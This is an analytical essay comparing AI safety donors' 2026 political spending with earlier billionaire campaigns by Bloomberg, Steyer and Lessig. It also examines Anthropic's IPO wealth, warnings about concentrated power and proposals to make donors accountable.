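Other rich Americans said they were balancing an entrenched interest before AI safety donors did. Three such campaigns entered the 2014 midterm elections. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, challenged the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun rights group. Tom Steyer, a hedge fund billionaire, opposed fossil fuel companies and the conservative network of the brothers Charles and David Koch. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, formed a super PAC to elect politicians who would get rid of super PACs. Bloomberg's campaign went furthest in recruiting large numbers of ordinary people, which the AI donors have not managed to do.

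### Everytown and the National Rifle Association

In 2012 the six largest national gun rights groups took in about $301 million, nearly 19 times the just over $16 million that went to six major gun control groups, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Decades-old gun control debate reshaped by new advocacy groups*. That ratio exaggerates the political gap, because the NRA also runs training and other programmes. The NRA spent just under $3.5 million on lobbying in 2013. But the Brady Campaign, an older gun control group, had only about $3 million a year for all its work, according to the ASU Lodestar Center's *Bloomberg*.

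In April 2014 Bloomberg pledged $50 million to a new organisation, Everytown for Gun Safety. Its president, John Feinblatt, called it "a counter weight to the gun lobby", according to ABC News' *Can $50 Million Buy Michael Bloomberg Gun Control?* (2014). Bloomberg said of the aim, "We've got to make them afraid of us."

Everytown combined Mayors Against Illegal Guns, which Bloomberg had co-founded, with Moms Demand Action. The mayors' group had money and political contacts but few volunteers, which Moms Demand Action supplied. Shannon Watts, a mother in Indiana, had started Moms Demand Action as a Facebook page after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012. She had 75 Facebook friends, and the page soon had tens of thousands of followers. "We had the army," she said in MPR News' *A million-mom army and a billionaire take on the NRA* (2016). Watts had been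 a corporate communications executive and had donated to Democrats, so she was not quite the political novice that early news reports described, but her movement existed before Bloomberg funded it.

Much of the new money paid for professional organisers who supported the volunteers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How One Angry Mother Built an Army of Activists*. Everytown also trained more than 800 survivors of gun violence to speak in public and meet politicians.

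The political scientist Matt Grossmann expected the plan to fail. Supporters of gun control outnumbered opponents, but opponents voted more, joined more organisations and had more faith that they could influence government. Grossmann (2014) explained in *Money can't buy you the NRA* that the NRA also had the easier task, because it mostly tried to block changes, while even an equally strong rival would have to pass laws. In a data set of policy proposals, the NRA had opposed 139 changes and supported four, and it got its way on 82% of those it opposed.

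Everytown did better than this forecast, mostly in the states. By mid-2016 it had helped 13 states pass laws to keep guns from domestic abusers and helped win a ballot measure on background checks in Washington State. In 2022 Congress passed its first significant gun law in nearly 30 years. But gun rights supporters kept winning too, and 23 states stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed gun over roughly 15 years.

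It is hard to say how much of the progress was due to Bloomberg's money. In *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?*, Goss and Lacombe studied more than 4,400 letters about gun laws printed in four newspapers between 1980 and 2019. Letters in favour of gun control began a sustained rise in the mid-2000s, when the main gun control groups were small and their budgets flat. Their combined budgets rose from about $12 million in 2010 to $162 million in 2019. Public engagement therefore rose before the big donations, and they attribute it to repeated mass shootings, looser state gun laws and party polarisation. The number of letters grew faster after the new groups arrived, so the money may have helped later. Letter writers are not typical citizens, but the order of events is fairly clear.

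Other research suggests that patrons can help movements grow. In the earlier book *Disarmed*, Goss named a lack of patrons as one reason gun control had never become a true national movement. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 55 gun organisations, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after shocking events, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. Even if a rich donor cannot create public anger, they can pay organisers' salaries after the news coverage stops.

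### Who runs Everytown?

The NRA's lobbying arm described Everytown as Bloomberg's "latest attempt to buy your rights" in *Bloomberg Rebrands Gun Control Apparatus, Pledges $50 Million to Fight NRA* (2014). It later called him a "would-be oligarch" in *Disaffected Gun Control Activist Exposes Bloomberg's "Top-down Bureaucracy"* (2017). The NRA had an obvious interest in saying so, but some supporters of stricter gun laws made a similar complaint. Micah Sifry, who writes about political organising, said that Everytown worked from the top down and left other groups to repeat Bloomberg's message.

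Everytown replied that Bloomberg provided a quarter of its revenue or less, and that it had 800,000 donors and 10 million members, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Michael Bloomberg and the Gun-Violence Prevention Movement* (2022). Later accounts for its political arm, a 501(c)(4), make this reply less convincing. Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund's *Financial Statements* (2026) show that two unnamed donors gave about 60% of the fund's contributions in 2023 and 66% in 2024. In 2024, they gave roughly $37 million and everyone else gave $19 million. The 2022 claim could still have been true, because it concerned earlier years and may have included Everytown's sister charity.

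Volunteers do not choose the leaders of Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund. The fund estimated that it had just over a million volunteers in 2024, but its legal members are its directors, who elect the board themselves. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists four voting directors at the end of that year, at least two of whom, Howard Wolfson and Dennis Walcott, had been deputy mayors under Bloomberg. Bloomberg's money gave the movement staff and campaigns, but it did not give volunteers formal power over the organisation.

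Everytown's volunteers do have some informal power. In 2017 Everytown sponsored events held by the Fraternal Order of Police, a police union, and an officer who had shot an unarmed Black man had been invited to one of them. Everytown ended the sponsorship after volunteers objected. Volunteers have also gained power outside the organisation. By Everytown's count, 333 of them won public office in the 2023–24 election cycle, which makes them accountable to voters in a way that donors are not.

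Dues gave the NRA's members limited power over the organisation. They paid for years while its leader, Wayne LaPierre, used its funds for private jets and holidays, and it took a New York jury to hold him liable. But income from dues then fell from $83 million in 2022 to $51.7 million in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the organisation shrank. Small donors could not punish Everytown as severely, because if 100,000 of them each withheld $25, its Action Fund would lose less than 5% of its contributions.

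The NRA's decline also weakens the case for Everytown as a counterweight. The NRA spent $55 million on the 2016 elections and $11 million in 2024, according to Scripps News' *NRA cuts spending, staff as it prepares for midterms*. In Virginia's 2025 elections it spent $25,000, while Everytown spent more than $1.5 million. Everytown can answer that it opposes permissive gun laws, which survive without the NRA's money. That is a reason to keep campaigning, but Everytown can no longer claim to be matching a richer opponent. The AI safety donors were in a similar position by October 2026.

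### Steyer's $74 million

Steyer's super PAC, NextGen Climate Action, aimed to make climate change a "wedge issue", meaning one that splits an opponent's supporters or brings out your own. Steyer said $100 million would be a "really cheap price" for influencing climate policy, according to *NextGen Climate Action* (2014), a profile by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. NextGen was a billionaire's counterweight to an industry, but its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, later advised on the creation of the AI industry's own political operation, Leading the Future.

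NextGen picked races for Senate or governor in seven states, targeting candidates who doubted that humans cause climate change or who took donations from the fossil fuel industry. Reuters' *Billionaire to Target 7 Midterm Candidates Who Get Climate Change* presented the effort as countering that industry's support.

Steyer put $74 million into the 2014 midterms, nearly all of it through NextGen (Overby, 2014, *Climate Change Activists Come Up Short In Midterm Elections*). NextGen's candidates won three of the seven main races, according to The New Republic's *Tom Steyer*. The Hill's *Half-victory for climate billionaire* credited him with winning half the races in which the group spent money. The larger plan still failed, because Republicans took control of the Senate. Steyer told HuffPost that he was "not regretting a dime" (*Tom Steyer Claims Success In Very Expensive Effort*).

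Steyer looked much more powerful than the Kochs in the public record because he gave more openly. David Koch's disclosed gifts came to $6.2 million, less than a tenth of Steyer's total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer was biggest of mega-donors, analysis shows* (2014). But the analysis left out gifts to nonprofits that keep their donors private, and the Koch network relied heavily on such groups, including Americans for Prosperity. Nobody could tell from the filings which side gave more. In 2026, by contrast, the safety donors' main fund kept its donor list private.

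Steyer's defenders could argue that his opponents had a clearer financial stake in climate policy than he did. ABC News' *Tom Steyer vs. The Koch Brothers* (2014) observed that the biggest donors on the right had ties to oil and gas. The Kochs' company refined oil, so limits on carbon emissions could cost it a great deal. Steyer spent $74 million on his campaign with no obvious business return.

Critics doubted that the contrast was so clear. An InsideSources opinion piece argued that Steyer's personal ambition and apparent hypocrisy had led people in both parties to question his motives. The hedge fund he founded had invested in coal. He also later ran for president, and his climate campaign may have given him a public reputation he could use. The Kochs had long held libertarian views on many subjects unrelated to oil, so they may have believed the arguments that also served their financial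 interests.

A more basic objection is that a politician who hopes for help in the next election has reason to listen to a major donor, whatever the donor's motives or holdings. Ferguson (2014), in *For Big Spenders, Short-Term Losses Mask Long-Term Influence*, argued that Steyer had not wasted his money even though most of his candidates lost, because he had become one of the country's most influential billionaires. After the defeat, NextGen changed its name to NextGen America and turned towards registering and mobilising young voters.

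### A super PAC to end super PACs

Lessig admitted from the start that he was using a method he wanted to abolish, the super PAC. "Ironic, I get it, but embrace the irony," he said in a video for his group, Mayday PAC, that IVN quoted. He saw no better alternative, according to Harvard Law School's *The Root of It All*. He also thought a super PAC with many small contributors would be different from one run by a few billionaires.

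Mayday partly lived up to the second claim. It met its target of $5 million on 4 July 2014 with gifts from about 50,000 people, averaging around $100 each. *The People's PAC* (Dubose, 2014) reported that donors in Silicon Valley were to match that sum. With money raised earlier, Mayday had more than $12 million, according to Common Dreams (2014). If the match was paid in full, wealthy donors supplied at least $5 million. Lessig would not name the matching donors until they had given, but promised that "all will be transparent".

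The plan was to test the method in a few races, then elect a Congress in 2016 that would change how campaigns are funded. This depended on voters caring about the subject. In a clip that On the Media played to introduce an interview with Lessig, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson said that voters "never have cared about campaign finance".

Mayday spent $7.6 million on eight contests, 97% of it supporting losing candidates, according to Trotter (2014) in *MayDay PAC's Candidates Sink*. Trotter's organisation opposes limits on campaign money and had reason to welcome the failure, but Mediaite's *Super PAC to End All Super PACs Loses Most of Their Races* also reported that all but two of the candidates lost, by wide margins. Trotter added that Mayday, by advertising, conceded its opponents' point that money helps inform voters.

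Lessig could reply that using a tool does not mean approving of it, just as a country can keep weapons while negotiating to ban them. His case was stronger than most such arguments because Mayday would have lost its own power if it had won. A law on testing AI models, by contrast, would leave AI safety donors as free to spend on elections as before.

After the defeat, Lessig handed the group to Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who had run for governor of New York, according to Mayday PAC's *MAYDAY in the News*. Super PACs, which the group had set out to end, are still legal, and the AI networks now use them.

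### The earlier donors and the five tests

| Test | Everytown | NextGen | Mayday | AI safety donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks an existing power | Clearly in 2014, less so after the NRA's decline | Yes, fossil fuel interests | Yes, large political donors | Clearly in late 2025, less so by October 2026 |
| Voters know the source | Bloomberg's role is public, but the accounts do not name the two largest donors | Yes | Large donors' names promised only after they paid | Partly, since most of the money passed through a nonprofit with a private list |
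| Public shares the aims | Most people want stricter gun laws, but opponents are more active | Voters ranked the environment low | Voters seldom treat it as a priority | Most people want AI rules, but few vote on them |
| Private gain | None obvious | No clear profit, possible political benefit | None obvious | Possible for Anthropic, its staff and its investors |
| Accountability | Volunteers can protest but not vote | Mainly to Steyer | Small donors could stop giving | Weak, except where membership bodies provide the money |

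The clearest difference between the AI donors and the earlier ones is private gain. Bloomberg made his fortune from financial data and news, and Steyer made his from a hedge fund. Neither was employed by the industry he wanted to restrain, whereas many AI safety donors are.

Anthropic's gifts look more like those of a natural gas company that pays for a campaign against coal. The company could be right that coal is dangerous, but it would also gain customers if coal plants closed. OpenAI's dissenting employees are closer to oil engineers who donate to NextGen, because strict rules could reduce the value of their shares, whereas Steyer risked only the money he gave.

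Working in the industry also gives safety donors knowledge that Bloomberg did not need. Data on gun deaths are public, but much of the evidence about dangerous AI behaviour comes from inside the companies. This is a good reason for the public to listen to AI researchers, but a weaker reason to accept their election spending, because researchers can publish their findings or testify to Congress without funding a super PAC.

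Employment may also limit what these donors are willing to support. Bloomberg could, without losing any income, have backed a law that closed every gun factory in the country. Someone with a salary and shares from an AI company has a reason to prefer rules that make the industry safer but let it keep growing. Such a donor might welcome independent testing but hesitate over a long moratorium on new models or data centres. Some insiders may favour a halt even if it would cost them a lot of money. Still, voters should ask which policies an insider leaves out, a question that mattered less with Bloomberg or Steyer.

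The description does not fit every safety donor. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000, does not work for an AI company. Mayday's Silicon Valley donors wanted campaign finance reform that would have reduced the influence of all large donors, including themselves. Anthropic's donors would be in a similar position if a safety law cost Anthropic at least as much as it cost its rivals.

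### Turning donor money into membership

Everytown spent its money very differently from the AI networks. In 2024 its Action Fund spent $22.2 million on salaries and benefits and $7 million, about 12% of its expenses, on political contributions. AI groups spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores in one primary, slightly less than Everytown paid in a year for the staff who work with its volunteers, lobby legislatures and run its campaigns.

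The NRA's strength came from organisation as well as money. Peter Levine, summarising an argument by the political scientist Hahrie Han, traces it to local gun clubs and other grassroots work. People who meet regularly for one purpose are easier to bring to a hearing than people who once clicked on an advertisement. Mayday raised $5 million online in a few weeks, but donating does not by itself give anyone a local group to join.

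AI safety donors would find it harder to copy Everytown than to copy Mayday. Moms Demand Action grew because parents could imagine a shooting at their own child's school, and survivors could describe what had happened to them. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no survivors to describe one. The people who feel the effects of AI now are more likely to be neighbours of data centres, workers who fear for their jobs, and parents worried about chatbots.

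A donor could pay organisers to help these people form local chapters, but many of the new members might care more about electricity bills than about testing frontier models. Guardrails Alliance has started with existing membership bodies, which already have to deal with such differences. If a group's members elected its board, they could vote to campaign for a limit on data centres, against the wishes and financial interests of the AI employees who paid to recruit them. Everytown's volunteers have no vote, so it has not faced that conflict in a board election.

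## Whether safety donors undercut their own warnings about concentrated power

Some of Anthropic's staff could already afford political donations larger than most people's yearly pay. They became far richer when the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, just over two weeks after the midterms. Some of the people who warn that AI could put too much wealth and power in a few hands are now among those few. If they use the money to elect politicians, they may add to the problem they warn about, even if they sincerely want laws that protect everyone.

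### What the listing was worth

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that its employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion in other share-based pay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts their combined wealth at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

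That average is misleading because early employees hold much more than recent ones. According to one estimate cited by Cameron, up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 early ones have more than $100 million. The median employee therefore has closer to $10 million.

Anthropic's seven founders have about $19.9 billion each, up from an estimated $3.7 billion in January, when Fortune (2026) reported that they had promised to give most of it away. They have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a separate fund for public benefit.

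*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. If all seven founders keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion, more than 50 times what Leading the Future's four main donors had given in total by the end of March.

Most of this money cannot be spent on politics yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings, well before the 2028 elections. If employees then spent 1% of their present holdings on politics, that would be $2.3 billion, nearly 50 times what the safety side had spent by mid-October 2026. Nothing suggests that they intend to, and the share price may fall, but they could easily afford it.

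### Plans for 2028

Anthropic is hiring someone to run a "presidential engagement" programme for the next presidential election, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*. The team will offer AI policy education to candidates in both parties "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives to talk to them, and plan for the party conventions and the handover to a new government. It will also run the company's political funding programme.

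Bruce Freed, who heads the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini he had not seen a company engage with a presidential election so formally. He saw it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation". Anthropic has often asked for regulation, so shaping it seems the more likely aim.

The employees' actions are harder to predict. Anton Leicht, the AI policy writer, expects many of them to spend money on changing policy. But global health and animal welfare charities hope for the same money, and some employees may stay out of politics.

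### The warnings

The best-known warning about AI wealth and political power comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing most of the population, because governments have to pay attention to people whose work keeps the country running. If AI does that work, he warns, ordinary citizens lose this leverage, and a small group could become rich enough to control government policy. "I worry it is already starting to happen," he wrote.

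Amodei compares the present with the late 19th century, when John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of the American economy. The same share today would be about $600 billion, a figure Elon Musk had already passed. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He recommends philanthropy, progressive taxation and companies that argue about policy without taking political sides. He wrote that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". A month later, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was becoming concentrated, according to Fortune (2026).

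Another safety advocate, Alex McCoy of Humans First, describes the problem more bluntly in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, blaming "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives."

OpenAI has made a similar promise. The first principle in its June policy agenda is to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few" (OpenAI, 2026). The agenda mostly addresses this by proposing to give people access to AI tools, although it also mentions tax reform and public wealth funds. Its election proposals cover deepfakes and labels for AI-made advertising, but not political donations by people who own AI companies.

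### Hypocrisy

Quartz fairly described Amodei's essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital", but the source of the money doesn't make the warning wrong. He bases it on an argument about citizens' leverage and on public data about wealth, and readers can assess both without trusting him. The listing even supports his case, since it left seven people with nearly $20 billion each.

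He is probably not a hypocrite about money, either. He wrote that he does not oppose people making a lot of it, and he has promised to give most of his away. Relative to his stake in Anthropic, the $1 million he gave to the Public First super PAC was like someone with $200,000 giving $10. He could easily give a hundred times as much.

The charge is stronger when it concerns power. Through a special share, the founders together keep 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Each founder has a say in how that share votes as long as they keep 2% of the main class of shares they held at the listing, so any of them could give away the other 98% and still help control the company. Their control is limited because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the board.

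The founders' defenders can say that control lets the founders resist investors who would put profit before safety, and that may well be a good reason to keep it. But powerful people often believe that power is safer with them than with anyone else, and Amodei had asked the industry's leaders to give up their own power.

Hypocrisy matters more when donors ask the public to trust them. The founders can withdraw their pledges, and Public First Action does not name its donors, so outsiders have to rely on the donors' character. The same standard applies to OpenAI, which promises to resist concentrated power while its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to the industry's main political network.

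### Whether the spending defeats its purpose

Amodei fears that a small group could use its wealth to control policy. A few dozen people with AI fortunes do a modest version of this when they pay to choose members of Congress, whatever those members believe. But the donors could still make power less concentrated overall if the laws they win reduce that concentration more than their spending increases it.

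The trade-off can be written down roughly. Suppose a law would remove R units of dangerously concentrated power, and the donors' money raises the chance of passing it by p. The money also gives the donors D units of lasting influence over politicians. The spending reduces concentrated power only if

p × R > D

If the money raises the law's chance of passing by five percentage points and the law is worth 40 units, the expected gain is 2 units. The spending helps if the donors gain 1 unit of influence and backfires if they gain 3. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the law's chance of passing and the donors' influence are likely to rise together, because money that changes what Congress does also gives politicians a reason to please whoever has it.

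Whether safety donors undercut their own warnings depends on which kind of power is the concern. If government could block a dangerous model, company executives would lose some of their freedom to decide what risks everyone else must take. Such a law would not change who owns the companies' shares, what the shares are worth or how much their owners can spend on elections. The 2026 campaigns were mainly about safety rules and state laws, so even complete success would not have changed the donors' wealth.

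Safety donors reply that abstaining would leave elections to their opponents. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that AI policy will attract large sums "even if every last safetyist abstains". This reply was stronger in late 2025 than a year later, after the safety side had spent more. Donors can also limit their spending without abstaining, for example by matching their opponents and stopping when they stop.

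Another defence is that influencing an election gives donors much less power than controlling advanced AI would. A company whose systems could do most human work might have more power than any member of Congress, so a few million dollars could be a small price for restraining it. But Congress can decide who may build and release such systems, so donors who influence Congress also gain some influence over AI. Amodei can't easily use this defence, because in his essay he treats control of government by a wealthy group as a danger in itself. The defence also sets no limit on spending, since a large enough danger would justify any amount.

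Safety donors can also point out that regulation would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. If a strict law cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, its employees would lose about $46 billion. Critics who suspect regulatory capture would answer that a law might raise the price instead.

Anthropic seems aware that share wealth can change people's motives. It has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). But even a costly safety law would restrict its staff only as AI developers, not as political donors. Mayday PAC, by contrast, wanted laws that would have ended its own power.

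The new fortunes may also weaken oversight even if none of the money is spent on elections. Anthropic's employees are likely to fund groups that assess AI companies, including their own. Suppose one of these groups gets half its budget from them and concludes that Anthropic should stop training its next model. Even if nobody threatened the group, its director would know that publishing the conclusion might lose it that funding. Some effective altruists already worry about this. Over the next few years, researchers could check whether groups that call for binding limits on Anthropic grow as fast as groups whose work the company finds useful.

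### Making such spending normal

Before safety donors adopted this kind of campaign, the courts had allowed it for 16 years and the crypto industry had shown in 2024 how well it could work. Their spending does not change the law, but it may change what people are willing to excuse. Someone who distrusts an oil company's super PAC might tolerate one that promises to prevent a catastrophe, and other industries could learn to make the same kind of promise. Both AI networks already describe their spending as a response to somebody else's.

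The precedent is worse if donors may spend much more than the opponents they aim to counter. In the Manhattan primary, AI groups spent about $19 million supporting Alex Bores in response to about $8 million spent against him. If his opponents had responded in the same proportion, they would have spent about $45 million.

The 2026 campaigns may not have made people more accepting of such money. The winner in Manhattan rebuked both companies, and future donors may see the election as a warning.

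Anthropic's presidential programme could turn out to be the more attractive model, because teaching candidates about AI puts less pressure on them than paying for attack ads, and offering it to both parties is fairer than helping only one. If it works, other AI companies will probably want their own programmes. A tenants' union could not afford to brief every serious presidential candidate, so the gap between rich and poor groups would widen even if nobody bought advertisements.

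### Criticism from inside the movement

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who take catastrophic risks seriously. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp study existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a critique they first released in 2021, they argue that the field's dominant approach depends on beliefs few people hold, such as a duty to bring about vast numbers of technologically enhanced future beings. They call it "undemocratic" to tie humanity's fate to the beliefs of a powerful minority, and note that the field is "disproportionately supported by billionaires and millionaires".

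The political theorist Hélène Landemore defines an elite as a group of people with decision-making power whom a random draw from the population would probably not have picked. Anthropic's new rich easily meet the second part of that definition. A random sample of 1,000 American adults would have only about a 1% chance of including even one of the 2,800 or so employees with more than $10 million.

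Cremer and Kemp were writing about research and advice to governments, though they thought privileged influence was even riskier in carrying out policies. Their argument applies less neatly to the 2026 campaigns, because a voter can want independent tests of AI models without having any view about enhanced future beings. Polls suggest that many voters do want AI rules.

The objection is more serious for decisions that polls haven't covered, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster medical research. Cremer and Kemp want wider groups of citizens to deliberate about such choices. A donor who agreed with them could pay for a citizens' assembly on AI and promise to support whatever it recommended.

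Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, made a more practical criticism in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its own power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and favouring job candidates who share its concerns. He attributed this to the community's focus on results, great sense of urgency and concentration on elites, and did not accuse anyone of selfishness.

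Ngo thought that because outsiders cannot easily tell sincere motives from self-interested ones, they would judge the community by how much power it gained, and resist it. He listed attacks on billionaire philanthropy as one form this resistance had already taken. He recommended work that informs the public or keeps power from becoming too concentrated. He also warned against believing that it is your job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that belief leads people to try to control others.

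The launch of Leading the Future fits this prediction fairly well, since its leaders said they were responding to "a vast force" trying to slow AI down. But the industry also had commercial reasons to fight regulation, and might have fought it even if the safety movement had been much humbler. A later reviewer of Ngo's post argued that AI safety was bound to divide the parties once it became a prominent issue, unless the United States changed its electoral system. On that view, safety donors could not have avoided a backlash by being more modest.

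Ngo now regards the way AI companies captured "AI safety" as the most important lesson of the past decade. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer, made a similar point by saying that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you "might think that something was going wrong". A movement that relies on gifts of Anthropic shares will find this criticism harder to answer.

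Some ordinary members of the movement are uneasy too. One effective altruist wrote on the movement's online forum that the growing political spending felt undemocratic and unsettling, but was unsure whether it was good or bad. The mood reminded the writer of 2022, when the movement was receiving large sums from the crypto exchange FTX shortly before it collapsed. The writer did not suspect a similar fraud at Anthropic, and worried more about how easy money and closeness to power affect people's judgement.

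### Safety advocates against Anthropic

Safety advocates and Anthropic's shareholders do not always seem to share the same interests, though some critics treat them as one group. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People who wanted to protect the value of Anthropic's shares would hardly have published this just before the shares went on sale.

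The statement is good evidence that a leading safety organisation will attack Anthropic even when doing so could cost it money. It doesn't show that the signatories would refuse donations from Anthropic's staff. It also doesn't measure opinion among safety advocates, because people who want faster AI progress signed it too.

Anthropic's shareholders do not agree with one another either. Shultz found in state records that Tom Brown, the co-founder who gave to a Republican super PAC, also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Leicht reports that some would-be safety donors want companies to withhold their best models, while others believe the only safe way to develop AI is to release it gradually to the public. Some favour nationalisation. But these people are all rich and own much the same kind of asset, so their disagreements are no substitute for the public's.

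### Many funds instead of one

Leicht thinks the safety movement should make better use of this variety. Donors who care about AI safety can now choose from only a handful of advocacy groups, which use similar tactics. He proposes many separate funds with their own staff, messages and allies, or "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". A conservative candidate could work with a national security group, for instance, and a left-wing populist with a group that has no ties to AI companies.

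He expects this to reduce wasteful fights. When two large networks compete, each has reason to attack the other's candidates, and opponents can easily raise money by pointing to a single cluster of donors. He also thinks money does more to get politicians interested in AI than to win them elections, so a donor gains more by reaching new politicians than by adding to a fund that already has enough. He takes seriously the opposing view that one large organisation with one plan has a better chance of passing a law.

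Separate funds would spread some power. A politician who offends a group controlling $100 million has a serious problem, but if that money is split among 20 groups that disagree, she may lose one supporter and find another. With separate funds, Lori Trahan might have had defenders when a safety group ran advertisements against her draft bill. Donors would also lose some control, because, as Leicht admits, experienced political staff will not take tactical orders from their funders.

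But this power would move to other donors and their professional staff. Leicht measures success by "fidelity", or how accurately political organisations represent the beliefs of donors and experts. By that standard, the system works if the range of opinion among wealthy AI employees reaches Congress intact. A nurse or a bus driver gains nothing from it unless a donor shares their view. Voters would also find it harder to trace money through 20 groups than through one.

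Leicht concedes that the plan may seem "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist", but replies that the money is coming anyway. His most troubling argument is that politicians can win votes by attacking rivals who take AI money if only a few do, but if safety money is everywhere, "no one is incentivised to lead the backlash". That may be good tactics, but voters' anger is one of the few checks on large donors that the courts have left in place. A plan to prevent a backlash would make the donors less accountable, however many funds they used.

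### Promises that donors could make

Safety donors could answer much of this criticism by limiting their own power, and disclosure is the easiest place to start. Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's gifts on elections, so it could also have required the group to name its other large donors. None of the group's known donors has publicly made further gifts conditional on the group publishing its donor list.

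A spending cap would deal more directly with the precedent. Donors could promise, for example, to spend no more than 125% of what the other side spends in any race. In Manhattan, that would have held the groups supporting Bores to about $10 million, roughly half of what they spent. Several groups would have to keep the promise together, which the law allows. The ban on using Anthropic's gifts in elections is the nearest thing to a cap so far, but it does not limit what the company's founders and staff give.

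Giving members control would be the hardest promise for these donors to keep. Existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a poll that Transformer cites, and a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Leicht fears that a popular movement would drop catastrophic risk in favour of causes that attract crowds, such as stopping data centres. McCoy thinks safety advocates have to accept such allies because they will never match the industry's money without them.

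If members elected the people who spend the money, AI employees might end up paying for priorities they do not share. If they were willing to accept that, it would be strong evidence that they were not simply buying influence for their own views. Guardrails Alliance comes closest to this arrangement, but its wealthy individual donors have not handed their decisions to the members of the organisations that help fund it.

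Donors could also support campaign finance reform. The courts rule out caps on independent spending, but Congress could still require groups such as Public First Action to name the donors who fund their election spending. Safety donors could ask every candidate they help to vote for such a law. Leicht writes that in another life he would have loved to work on campaign finance reform, but he believes AI is moving too fast to wait for it. Donors who put off reform for that reason in 2028 will probably do so again in 2030.

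None of the main safety donors is publicly known to have accepted a spending cap, handed control to members or made campaign finance reform a condition of their support. The founders' 80% pledge is much larger than anything they have given to politics, but they can revoke it, and it covers only philanthropy. The progressive taxation Amodei calls for could do more to address the concentrated wealth he warns about, because elected governments would decide how to spend the revenue. He and the other founders could show their commitment to it by funding candidates who promise to tax AI fortunes, including the founders' own.
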